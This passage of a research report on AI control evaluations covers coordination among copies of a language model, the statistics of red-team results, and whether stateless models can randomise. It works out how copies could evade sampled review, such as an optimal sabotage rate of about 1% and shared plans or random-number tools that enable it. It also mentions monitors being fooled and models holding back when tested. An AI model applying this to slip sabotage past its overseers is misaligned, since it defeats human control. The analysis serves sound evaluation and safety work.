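An option may stand out for reasons unrelated to its payoff. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* reports that experiments have shown labels alone to be very effective at helping people coordinate when every way of matching gives everyone the same payoff. Researchers agree less on how people do this. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2008) tested two explanations. In the first, players share beliefs about which option others are initially drawn to, before any reflection, and choose accordingly. In the second, team reasoning, players ask what the two of them should do together instead of what each should do alone.

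Researchers measure success with a coordination index, which is the probability that two players picked at random from a group chose the same option. If *N* players take part and *k* of them choose a given option, that option contributes *k*(*k* − 1) matching pairs out of *N*(*N* − 1). (Both counts include each pair twice, once in each order.) Suppose that ten players choose among five options, and six choose the first, three the second and one the third. The index is

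(6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 36/90 = 0.4

Multiplying 0.4 by the number of options, 5, gives a normalised index of 2. Random choice gives about 1, so these players matched twice as often as they would have by chance. If all ten had agreed, the index would have been 5.

### How well language models match

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 questions from each city. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 under each of three random orderings of the options. The instructions came in three versions. Under "pick", the model chose an option. Under "guess", it had to guess another language model's choice. Under "coordinate", it and another language model had to choose the same option.

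Their averages for two families of models, with no extra hints in the instructions, are below. All the scores are normalised indices.

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
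| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The "pick" rows are the most relevant to copies of a model. When people choose for themselves, their answers match barely more often than chance, while the models' answers match about twice as often as chance. The models do this without being asked to match and without needing to reason about each other.

Results were weaker when Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families. The mixed group was still competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat it on the Nottingham ones under "guess" and "coordinate". Restricting the group to one family improved matching substantially, because the answers varied less. It is unclear how much this narrowed the gap on the Nottingham questions. Aharon and colleagues write that people stayed ahead there even within families, but in their own averages the Llama models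 beat people under "coordinate", by 2.50 to 2.18. This comparison used families rather than copies of a single model, and copies should be even more alike.

The Nottingham failures suggest how the models were choosing. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than their 2.80 when they were only picking. Another question offered several years, and many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number on the list. On a question about times of the week, people settled on Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. The models' score on that question rose to 4.74 when they were told to answer like someone from Nottingham, but the same hint did not help on a question about places, where people had settled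 on Florida.

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and found that more reasoning did not consistently improve their scores and sometimes lowered them. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list. Because the order was random, this spread its answers over different options and lowered its score. Two copies that saw the same list in the same order would have matched, so the experiment may understate how well identical copies would do in identical situations. But copies in a real deployment would usually be working on different tasks and would have no common list to choose from.

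The evidence on reasoning comes from two open-weight models, so it is weak grounds for conclusions about the strongest current ones. Still, it fits the "pick" results. The models seem to match mostly because they share habits, and only a little because they work out what a partner would do.

Shared habits don't help when the copies need to do different things. Suppose two teammates face two doors, and the team scores if at least one of them finds the unlocked door. If they can agree on a plan beforehand, one goes left, the other goes right, and they always succeed. Identical copies with identical instructions have no way to decide which of them should go left. If both follow a focal point, they end up at the same door. The best chance of success they can guarantee is 3/4, by each tossing a separate coin. Aharon and colleagues' multiple-choice questions reward only matching answers, so they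 do not measure how much a plan helps when copies need to act differently.

### An opponent who knows the habit

Focal points help copies match each other, but the blue team can also run the model as often as it likes and count the answers. In the matching game with two doors, suppose that going left is focal and each copy goes left with some fixed probability. The table compares an opponent who unlocks a door at random with one who knows that probability.

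| How the two copies choose | Chance that they match | Score against a random opponent | Score against an informed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each goes left half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each goes left 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Each always goes left | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both follow one hidden coin | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Copies with a perfect focal point match as often as copies with a hidden coin, and do as well against an inattentive opponent. But the copies with the focal point score nothing against an informed opponent. The coordination index is the same in both cases because it measures only whether players match. The value of the matching game also depends on randomness that the teammates share and the opponent cannot see, so the coin would be worth nothing if the opponent could see it.

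People are drawn to salient options even when it hurts them to be predictable. In a hide-and-seek game, one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match, so both should ignore how the options are labelled. *Fatal attraction* reanalysed experiments in which players did not ignore the labels, and attributed this to players who think only a few steps ahead. Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, describes a later dispute over whether this explanation for the effect of salience holds in other games. Language models with a similar weakness would be easier to anticipate.

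But predictability matters only if the opponent can act on it, which depends on who commits first. By von Neumann's theorem, the order doesn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game, but Anagnostides and colleagues point out that it can matter for teams whose members draw independently. A team that commits first in the matching game can guarantee only 1/4. If the opponent commits first to unlocking each door half the time, and the teammates know this, they can both go left and score 1/2. They don't need a hidden coin, because against fixed odds some definite set of actions always does at least as well as any random plan. They only need to settle on the same set, and a focal point may be enough for that.

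A control evaluation usually has this order, so in a one-shot game a red team with full knowledge can reach the correlated value without a hidden coin or any other shared randomness. Deployed copies might do as well if they also knew the odds and had the same habit. If they didn't know the odds, the blue team could exploit the habit by always unlocking the right-hand door, and copies that always go left would score 0. This strategy works only against copies that don't know about it, as with the guard who never leaves the richer site.

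## Unlimited search, and what a red team's win or loss proves

A red team that knows the safeguards and gives every copy the same plan still has to find a plan that works. The value of unlimited search depends on whether the red team tries out its strategies before the test or during it.

### Preparation and attempts

Preparation is everything the red team does before the test: writing strategies, running them against a private copy of the control protocol and dropping the ones that fail. An attempt is an attack on the safeguards while they are in use. A strategy that fails during preparation only wastes time, but a failed attempt may raise an alarm, and the blue team can then shut the model down.

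Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of causing harm, a 50% chance of setting off an alarm before it does any harm, and a 45% chance of failing unnoticed. If the attacker could continue after an alarm, ten attempts would have a 40% chance of at least one success. If the first alarm ends the deployment, the attacker can try again only after an unnoticed failure, so its chance of ever succeeding is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%, even with unlimited attempts. A test that let the red team continue after an alarm would overstate the chance of harm more than fourfold with ten attempts, and elevenfold with no limit.

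The lower figure assumes the blue team can react between attempts. If a hundred copies attack in the same minute, they may all finish before anyone reads the first alarm. But copies of a stateless model can't learn from each other's failures. Running more copies gives the model more tries at the attack it would have chosen anyway, whereas preparation lets the red team choose a better one.

Cryptographers also make this distinction. *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models* describes an attacker who computes in advance to speed up a later online attack, and treats the result as a limited number of bits of "advice". In a control evaluation, the advice would be the instructions the red team writes into the model's prompt.

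A precise security claim in cryptography usually states a limit on each kind of effort an attacker can make. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) gives the example of a claim that an attacker limited to 2¹⁰⁰ bit operations and 2⁵⁰ blocks of message has at most a 2⁻²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of breaking a method for detecting tampering with messages. The probability is meaningful only with these limits, the first on computation and the second on contact with the system under attack.

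### The search budget is part of the claim

A few ciphers are secure against any attacker. The one-time pad combines a message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. Every possible message of that length could have produced the enciphered text under some key, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could list all the candidates and still not know which one the sender wrote. Most ciphers are secure only against attackers with limited computing power. Anyone who can try all 2⁵⁶ keys, about 72 quadrillion, can break a cipher with a 56-bit key.

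More preparation helps an attacker against some AI safeguards but not others. If perfect reviewers read a random 10% of outputs, an attacker has a 90% chance of slipping one bad output past them, however long it prepares. But some wording may make a language-model monitor overlook sabotage, and whether an attacker finds that wording depends on how long it searches. If the search were unlimited, the blue team would have to assume that the red team would find such wording.

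So when a red team fails against such a monitor, the result should be reported with how much the team searched, for example "Five people searched for six weeks, and their best strategy succeeded in 2% of single attempts." Others can assess that result and try to beat it. The same test doesn't support the much broader claim that the monitor is secure.

The standard definitions of security in cryptography count the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it. Bernstein and Lange give strong evidence that attacks exist which would break AES-128, a standard cipher, with high probability in far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ steps that cryptographers had assumed. They give similar evidence for several other widely used systems. These attacks count under the standard definitions, but they pose no practical threat because finding and running them would take more computation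 than conventional attacks do.

Sound ciphers therefore fail the definition. Bernstein and Lange conclude that a definition must allow every feasible attack and exclude infeasible ones. Unlimited search meets only the first requirement. They also found that the size of the error varied between systems. Leaving out the work of finding the attack cut the exponent in the work needed to break elliptic-curve systems by a factor of 1.5, but by only 1.16 for RSA, an older kind of public-key system. If safeguards vary in the same way, a blue team can't correct for an over-generous search by subtracting the same amount from every result, and the search may change which safeguard looks best.

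### The best of a hundred strategies

Searching over many strategies also tends to inflate the measured success rate of the one the red team picks. Suppose a red team writes 100 strategies, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on about 280 cases, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points. Some strategies will score above 50% by luck. If the red team picks the one with the highest score, that score will be about 57.5%, although the strategy is no better than the others.

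Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the size of this selection bias. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the luckiest of *N* results will on average exceed the truth by about

(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))

standard errors. Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. With *N* = 100 this is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5 standard errors, which makes 7.5 points in the example. Ten strategies would give a bias of a little under 5 points and a thousand would give nearly 10, so the first few strategies do most of the damage.

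Bailey and colleagues were writing about finance, where analysts test many trading strategies on past prices and present the best. They calculate that an analyst with five years of data who tries more than 45 independent strategies is almost certain to find one that looks good but is worthless. They complain that analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried, which leaves investors unable to judge the result. A red team should report how many strategies it tried for the same reason.

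The bias is usually smaller than the formula suggests. Similar strategies tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so 100 variations on one idea count as far fewer than 100 independent strategies. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) also proves that the boost from luck is largest when all the candidates are equally good. If one is truly better, it tends to win on merit, and luck adds less to its score. Quadrupling the number of test cases halves the bias.

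The usual fix is to choose the strategy on one set of test cases and measure it on fresh ones, where its earlier luck doesn't carry over. This stops working if the red team sees the new result, revises the strategy and tries again, because the fresh cases then become part of the search. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who announced a trading strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results six months later, using prices that did not yet exist. A red team could do something similar by submitting its strategy before the blue team draws up the final tasks.

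Testing the chosen strategy on fresh cases corrects the estimate of its success rate, but it doesn't correct a poor choice of strategy. Suppose two strategies have true success rates of 40% and 44%, and the red team picks the weaker one because it happened to score 47%. That score is 7 points above the true rate of the chosen strategy but only 3 points above that of the best one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that the difference between these two errors always equals what the chooser loses by picking the wrong option, which here is 4 points. A fresh test would give about 40%, so an upper limit on the danger based on it would be 4 points too low.

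In simulations, Berman and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. The uncorrected score did well when the options differed a lot, while methods that split the data did well when the options were similar. Correcting the bias tends to make the estimate noisier. A red team would probably do best to use all its rehearsal data to choose among its options, then run a separate final test.

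Selection bias in the red team's favour makes the safeguards look worse than they are, which errs on the side of caution. Selection by the blue team has the opposite effect. If it tests 100 equally good protocols against one attack and keeps the one against which the attack succeeds least often, the same arithmetic makes that protocol look about 7.5 points safer than it is. The blue team's chosen protocol therefore needs fresh test cases as much as the red team's chosen attack does.

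### When two success rates can be compared

A 20% success rate may be alarming or reassuring, depending on the rates for the alternatives. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing two rates is meaningful when they estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each measures its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). Its examples are jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but control evaluations face the same difficulties.

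One of their examples is an earlier study that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak and 31% for a rival method. The new method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising one, while the rival generated only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the study mostly compared many tries with one.

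Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its responses highly random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A red team that reports the best of many attempts should therefore show that its strategy beats simple repetition.

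A single-attempt success rate isn't enough to calculate a many-attempt rate. Suppose attacks succeed in 20% of single attempts. If they always succeed on one task in five and never on the others, extra attempts add nothing. If they succeed 20% of the time on every task, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 89% of the time. In Chouldechova and colleagues' data, the single-response success rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

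The second condition can fail through the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the reported rate will on average be

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

In one of their examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the reported rates are 60% and 46%.

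False positives matter most when successes are rare, as a blue team hopes they will be. Suppose 1% of attempts to plant a flaw succeed. A judge that recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes will report a success rate of about 5.9%. The safeguards would look nearly six times worse than they are, and weakening the red team would not fix the error.

### What a failed attack proves

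Even an accurate success rate does not show whether the safeguards are good, because a strong red team may beat good safeguards as well as bad ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a measure of evidence that accounts for this. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company, and so may have a commercial interest in how people value security tests, but the argument rests on short algebra that anyone can check.

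Kaur writes about safe and unsafe models, but the same formulas work for safeguards. Call safeguards good if they would keep the risk from the deployed model acceptably low, and bad if they would not. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the red team's attack succeeds against bad safeguards, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against good ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the safeguards are good go up by a factor of

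(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)

The base-2 logarithm of this factor gives the evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds, and two bits quadruple them.

If a red team has *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, its failure multiplies the odds that the safeguards are good by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Someone who started at even odds should now be 90% confident that the safeguards are good. If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both 0.9, the red team fails one time in ten whether or not the safeguards are good, so the factor is 1 and its failure provides no evidence.

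Both red teams beat bad safeguards 90% of the time, so a report that gave only this figure would make them look equally useful. They differ in discrimination, which is how much a test's results differ between good and bad safeguards. Kaur also gives a case in between, with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.85, where five failed attacks in a row provide 2.92 bits, less than the first red team provides by failing once.

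### Passing a harsh test and failing one

A successful attack multiplies the odds that the safeguards are *bad* by *q*₁/*q*₀. For the red team with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, this factor is again 9, so a win and a loss are equally informative.

Now give the red team so many advantages that it beats bad safeguards 99% of the time and good ones 90% of the time. Its failure multiplies the odds that the safeguards are good by 0.10/0.01, or 10, which is 3.3 bits. Its success multiplies the odds that they are bad by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which is 0.14 bits. An undecided observer who sees this red team win should move from 50% to about 52% confident that the safeguards are bad. The table adds a weak red team for comparison. (All the rates are illustrations, not measurements.)

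| Red team | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Bits for the safeguards if it fails | Bits against them if it wins | How often good safeguards pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 90% |
| Equally strong against everything | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Over-strong | 0.99 | 0.90 | 3.32 | 0.14 | 10% |
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 3.32 | 99% |

Passing a harsh test is strong evidence that the safeguards are good, but failing it is only weak evidence that they are bad. With a weak red team, failing is the stronger evidence. Good safeguards fail the harsh test nine times in ten, so the blue team will nearly always get the uninformative result. If it treats each failure as proof that the safeguards are bad, it will discard good ones or add more.

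How serious this drawback is depends on the standard of proof. Kaur bases the standard on how much worse it is to deploy something unsafe than to delay something safe. Suppose it is 100 times as bad, and a decision-maker starts from even odds. The evidence must then multiply the odds in favour of the safeguards by at least 100. The discriminating red team has to fail three times in a row, because two failures multiply the odds by only 81. Good safeguards will pass this test 73% of the time. The over-strong red team has to fail only twice in a row, but good safeguards will pass that test just 1% of the time. Using the over-strong team does reduce the chance that bad safeguards pass, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

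A blue team could keep testing after a loss, since each loss to the over-strong red team is such weak evidence against the safeguards. Good safeguards would pass one time in ten, gaining 3.32 bits of evidence, and would lose 0.14 bits each of the other nine times, for an average gain of about 0.2 bits per attack. They would need more than 30 separate attacks on average to reach the standard. Against the discriminating red team, good safeguards need three more passes than losses, which takes about four attacks on average.

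A blue team should still take a loss seriously, because a working attack shows that a particular hole exists, and the team may be able to close it easily. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar exception for red-teaming that looks for examples of failure rather than trying to measure a rate. But the existence of the hole doesn't show that the deployed model would have found it.

More search by the red team raises both *q*₁ and *q*₀. Bad safeguards have holes that are easy to find, so at first more search probably raises *q*₁ more than *q*₀ and improves the test. Once the red team beats nearly all bad safeguards, *q*₁ can barely rise, and more search mainly helps the red team beat good ones.

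### Counting trials and estimating the rates

Kaur's formula multiplies the evidence by the number of independent trials, so it matters what counts as a trial. If a red-teamer makes a hundred attempts and adjusts each based on the last, that is a single trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a different random seed, with nothing carried over. Kaur thinks miscounting trials is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

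A fixed strategy is simpler to evaluate, because each task can be a trial. If the strategy fails on all of 520 independent tasks, its true success rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A rate just under that limit would still allow more than 50 successes in 10,000 deployment opportunities. The bound also covers only that strategy, and it assumes independent tasks, whereas tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If tasks come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 of them carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, by a standard approximation that Kaur quotes.

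To estimate *q*₁, evaluators need what Kaur calls a positive control, a case they already know is bad. In a control evaluation, the blue team could deliberately weaken its own safeguards, without telling the red team, and measure how often the attack gets through. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the resulting rate. The estimate can also be too high. If the red team attacks through a model that holds back when it suspects a test, the red team may do well against the weakened safeguards and then fail against the real ones for reasons unrelated to their quality.

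*q*₀ is harder to estimate, because it requires safeguards that evaluators already know to be good. One candidate is a protocol too expensive to deploy, in which several experts read every output. The red team's success rate against it would include any wins caused by faults in the test, such as a judge who credits failed attacks. But cheaper safeguards might be good enough for the real model and still lose more often to the red team, so this rate could underestimate *q*₀ for them. Kaur notes that an upper limit on *q*₀ is enough for a conservative estimate. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and evaluators can establish only that *q*₀ is no more than 0.5, the evidence from a failed attack is at least log₂(0.5/0.1), or 2.3 bits.

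## Whether a stateless model can form and carry out a strategy unaided

How much a red team's affordances are worth depends on what a stateless model could do without them. To carry out a strategy unaided, it needs four abilities:

1. **Understanding the situation.** The model has to know roughly what the safeguards are, what happens when they catch something, and that other copies are in the same position.
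2. **Deriving a strategy.** It has to work out what to do, including how often to do it.
3. **Acting at the right frequency.** If the strategy calls for an attack in one call out of a hundred, each copy has to attack with a probability of 1%.
4. **Consistency across separate calls.** All the copies have to manage the first three in much the same way, although none can see what the others decided.

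An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose 1,000 copies each produce one output, and reviewers read a random 100 outputs before anyone uses the batch. If they find any sabotage, they throw away all 1,000. If each copy sabotages its output with probability *p*, the expected number of bad outputs that get through is

900*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

because 900 outputs go unread and the other 100 must all be clean. The best value of *p* is 1/101, just under 1%, which gets about 3.3 bad outputs through on average.

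The strategy fails if the copies lack any one of the four abilities. Copies that think the reviewers read only 10 outputs will aim for an attack rate of about 9%, and almost no attacks will get through. Copies that can't do the calculation have no rate to aim for. Copies that know the right rate is 1% but conclude that they should never attack do no harm. If each copy has a one in ten chance of misunderstanding the strategy and attacking outright, the batch survives review about once in 100,000, even if the rest follow the strategy correctly.

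Full knowledge of the safeguards supplies most of the first ability. A written plan supplies the second, because the red team does the calculation once and the copies only have to read the answer. If the plan also tells each copy whether to attack, it supplies the third and fourth. A red team with all its affordances could therefore succeed using a model that has none of the four abilities.

Researchers have tested the last three abilities with games and random choices. The prompts in these experiments describe the model's situation, so the results show little about whether a model could work it out for itself.

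### Deriving a rule without following it

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, using a separate call for each answer. When the requested probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. The model almost always answered "0" when the requested probability was below 50% and "1" when it was above. Seven other models did the same.

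This tendency overrode strong habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always chose "sun" over "moon" when the odds were exactly 50%, but it never did when Yang and Zhang lowered the probability of "sun" to 49%.

In another experiment, the models had to work out the probability themselves. The problem came from genetics, where laboratories read short stretches of RNA to estimate how active each gene is. One read matches genes A and B equally well, while 1,000 other reads have so far matched only A and 1,500 have matched only B. The model has to assign the ambiguous read to one gene so that the final totals reflect the true activity of both. If every copy of the model chose B, gene B would get all the ambiguous reads, so the right rule is to choose A 40% of the time (1,000 out of 2,500). All five models that Yang and Zhang tested derived this rule, but they chose A in almost no calls.

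Choosing B is partly defensible because B is the best guess about any single read, and the prompt asks for a single choice. The 40% rule makes sense only as a policy for many calls. But stateless copies would need this kind of policy to sabotage 1% of their outputs, and the defence does not apply to the simpler test, which states the probability outright.

The models were also less reliable at deriving a strategy when the problem looked less like a textbook exercise. In one of Yang and Zhang's games, a startup chooses between a luxury and an affordable product while a larger rival tries to match its choice. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the two match. Its safest plan is to choose luxury 60% of the time, which earns an average of $6 million whatever the rival does. The models seemed much less likely to look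 for such a plan here than in a coin-matching game with the same structure. In a sample answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that the rival would expect "affordable" and block it, so it chose luxury. If the rival had anticipated that reasoning, it would have chosen luxury too, and the startup would have earned nothing. A deployed model's situation would look more like the business story than the coin game, since nobody would label it a game theory problem.

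### Why separate calls give the same answer

Separate calls to a language model often don't vary on their own, even though the model chooses each word partly by chance. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) explain why in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score. If two tokens' scores differ by *g*, the odds between them are e^*g* to 1. A setting called temperature divides this gap, so a higher temperature makes the odds more even.

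On some of their tests, the log-probability gap between GPT-4o's top two answers was more than 14, or odds of over a million to one. A 70/30 split needs a gap of only 0.85. To get that split, the temperature would have to be about 14/0.85, or nearly 17, but the developer allows a maximum of 2. This may also be why Yang and Zhang saw almost no change when they set Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature.

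When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. It had interpreted the request correctly, since it gave the right proportions when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call.

The problem gets worse with instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of probability that a model puts on the wrong options. This error averaged 0.20 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for the tuned version. It also rose in two other model families. In a fourth, OLMo-2, it rose from 0.24 to 0.44, increasing with each stage of later training. Jang and colleagues suggest that rewards for single answers are partly responsible, because they make it optimal to repeat the best answer every time.

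Models are somewhat better at sampling from a requested distribution when they can see their earlier choices. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions. When a model wrote all the samples in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. With 1,000 separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed none of the tests. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models could produce reasonable batches of equally likely numbers, but not of numbers that follow a bell curve. Even then, the first number in each batch did not follow the requested distribution across runs, and a stateless copy with one decision to make produces only that first number.

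### A game that separates choosing from doing

When a model plays a game badly, it may have chosen the wrong strategy or failed to carry out the right one. Foster (2026) tested the two separately in *Do Language Models Mix?*, using three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Foster calls the commercial models "frontier", but they are smaller models in their makers' ranges. Except in one test of memory, the models made each decision in a fresh conversation, so each was equivalent to the choice of a separate stateless copy.

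The first test was asymmetric matching pennies. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. Each cell below gives Row's prize and then Column's, where *u* is a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000 and *k* is 2, 4 or 8. The prizes were hypothetical.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *ku*, *u* | *u*, 2*u* |
| Row plays Bottom | *u*, 2*u* | 2*u*, *u* |

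In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other can't gain by favouring one action. Column's prizes don't involve *k*, so Row should play Top half the time whatever the value of *k*. Column should play Left with probability 1/*k*. At *k* = 8, for example, either action gives Row an average of 1.875*u*. A bigger prize for Row should therefore change Column's behaviour but not Row's, which most people find counterintuitive.

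With reasoning on, all six models responded to their own prize when they played Row. At *k* = 8 they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of decisions, close to the 96% that Goeree and Holt found among people in 2001. A Column player who expects this can play Right and earn 2*u* almost every time, compared with 1.5*u* in equilibrium.

At *k* = 2 the models chose Top about half the time, but they weren't mixing. Foster used 12 versions of each prompt, which varied the actions' letters and order. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its decisions as Row, and the other models nearly always did the same, so the even split came from Foster's balanced design. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would have wrongly concluded that the models could mix.

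Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning, 16 replies from Gemma 4 and 12 from Qwen3.8. Every reply contained a correct derivation of the equilibrium, followed by an argument for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

If Column sticks to the equilibrium odds, Row earns as much by always choosing Top as by randomising. The prompt contained no instruction to randomise or even to maximise earnings, so the models' choices in this game don't by themselves show that they couldn't randomise.

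Gemini's replies also suggest that copies of a model can mispredict each other. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, and it played Right in every decision at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8. A copy playing Row against another copy would therefore have done better with Bottom. A shared plan removes this problem because each copy can read what the others will do.

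### Choosing at stated odds

The second test had no opponent or prizes. The prompt named one of two actions and gave the probability with which the model should choose it. Foster tested nine probabilities between 1% and 99%. With reasoning switched on, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the likelier action every time the odds were unequal. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 decisions, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Following the stated probabilities would have produced about 166 and 666 such choices.

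A model that always picked the likelier action, and split its choices evenly when the stated probability was 50%, would miss the stated probabilities by an average of 15.4 percentage points. The six models missed by 15.5 to 18.7 points, so they used the stated probabilities for little more than identifying the likelier action.

Reasoning before answering did not help. Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9.1 points when it answered immediately to 18.4 points when it reasoned first. Foster's keyword search found descriptions of the result of an imaginary draw in about 64% of Gemma 4's replies, but the model still chose the likelier action whenever the odds were unequal.

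For an attacker, it matters which way the error goes. When the stated probability was 1%, five of the models never chose the named action after reasoning, and Nemotron chose it in 0.2% of decisions. In the example with 1,000 copies, models like these would get few or no bad outputs through. Without reasoning, however, Nemotron chose the 1% action 56% of the time, and reviewers would catch an attack at that rate immediately. (The commercial models made only 120 decisions at each probability, so even a perfect randomiser would have had a 30% chance of never choosing the 1% action. But they also never chose an action with a stated probability of 10%, which a perfect randomiser would do about three times in a million.)

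In the memory test, Foster gave the models a record of their earlier choices as they made ten decisions. At a stated probability of 50%, five of the six models chose the named action between 49% and 55% of the time, mostly by alternating. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action. At a stated probability of one third, it chose the named action exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would produce that result in only about 12. The choices were predictable, but the totals were close to the stated probabilities. That could be enough for an attacker who only needs to keep the total low, so a model with access to its own notes may not need to randomise at all.

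### What a random number adds

Foster then repeated both tests with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could decide whether to use it and how to use the result. The table shows the models' average error in the stated-odds test, in percentage points. It also shows how much an opponent could gain in matching pennies by learning the models' habits, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium earnings.

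| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 56.2% | 13.7% |

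The tool nearly eliminated the models' errors when the odds were stated. A perfect randomiser would still have shown an average error of about 2.5 points over the number of decisions the commercial models made, and 1.3 points over the number the others made. Almost every time, the models drew one number and compared it with the stated probability. Their difficulty had been producing a random number, since they used one correctly when the tool supplied it.

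With the tool, four of the six models were still exploitable in the game, and an opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more against them than in equilibrium. The gains against the other two, Haiku and Luna, were too small to distinguish from zero. Foster estimated these gains by choosing the opponent's best reply based on half of each model's decisions and measuring its earnings on the other half.

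These four had different problems. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions at *k* = 2, where the actions looked equally good, but in only 7% when *k* was 4 or 8. Once one prize was clearly larger, it usually went for that prize without randomising. Nemotron nearly always drew a number but used the wrong odds. As Column at *k* = 8, it chose Left about 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. A plan that included the odds and an instruction to use the tool would have fixed both problems.

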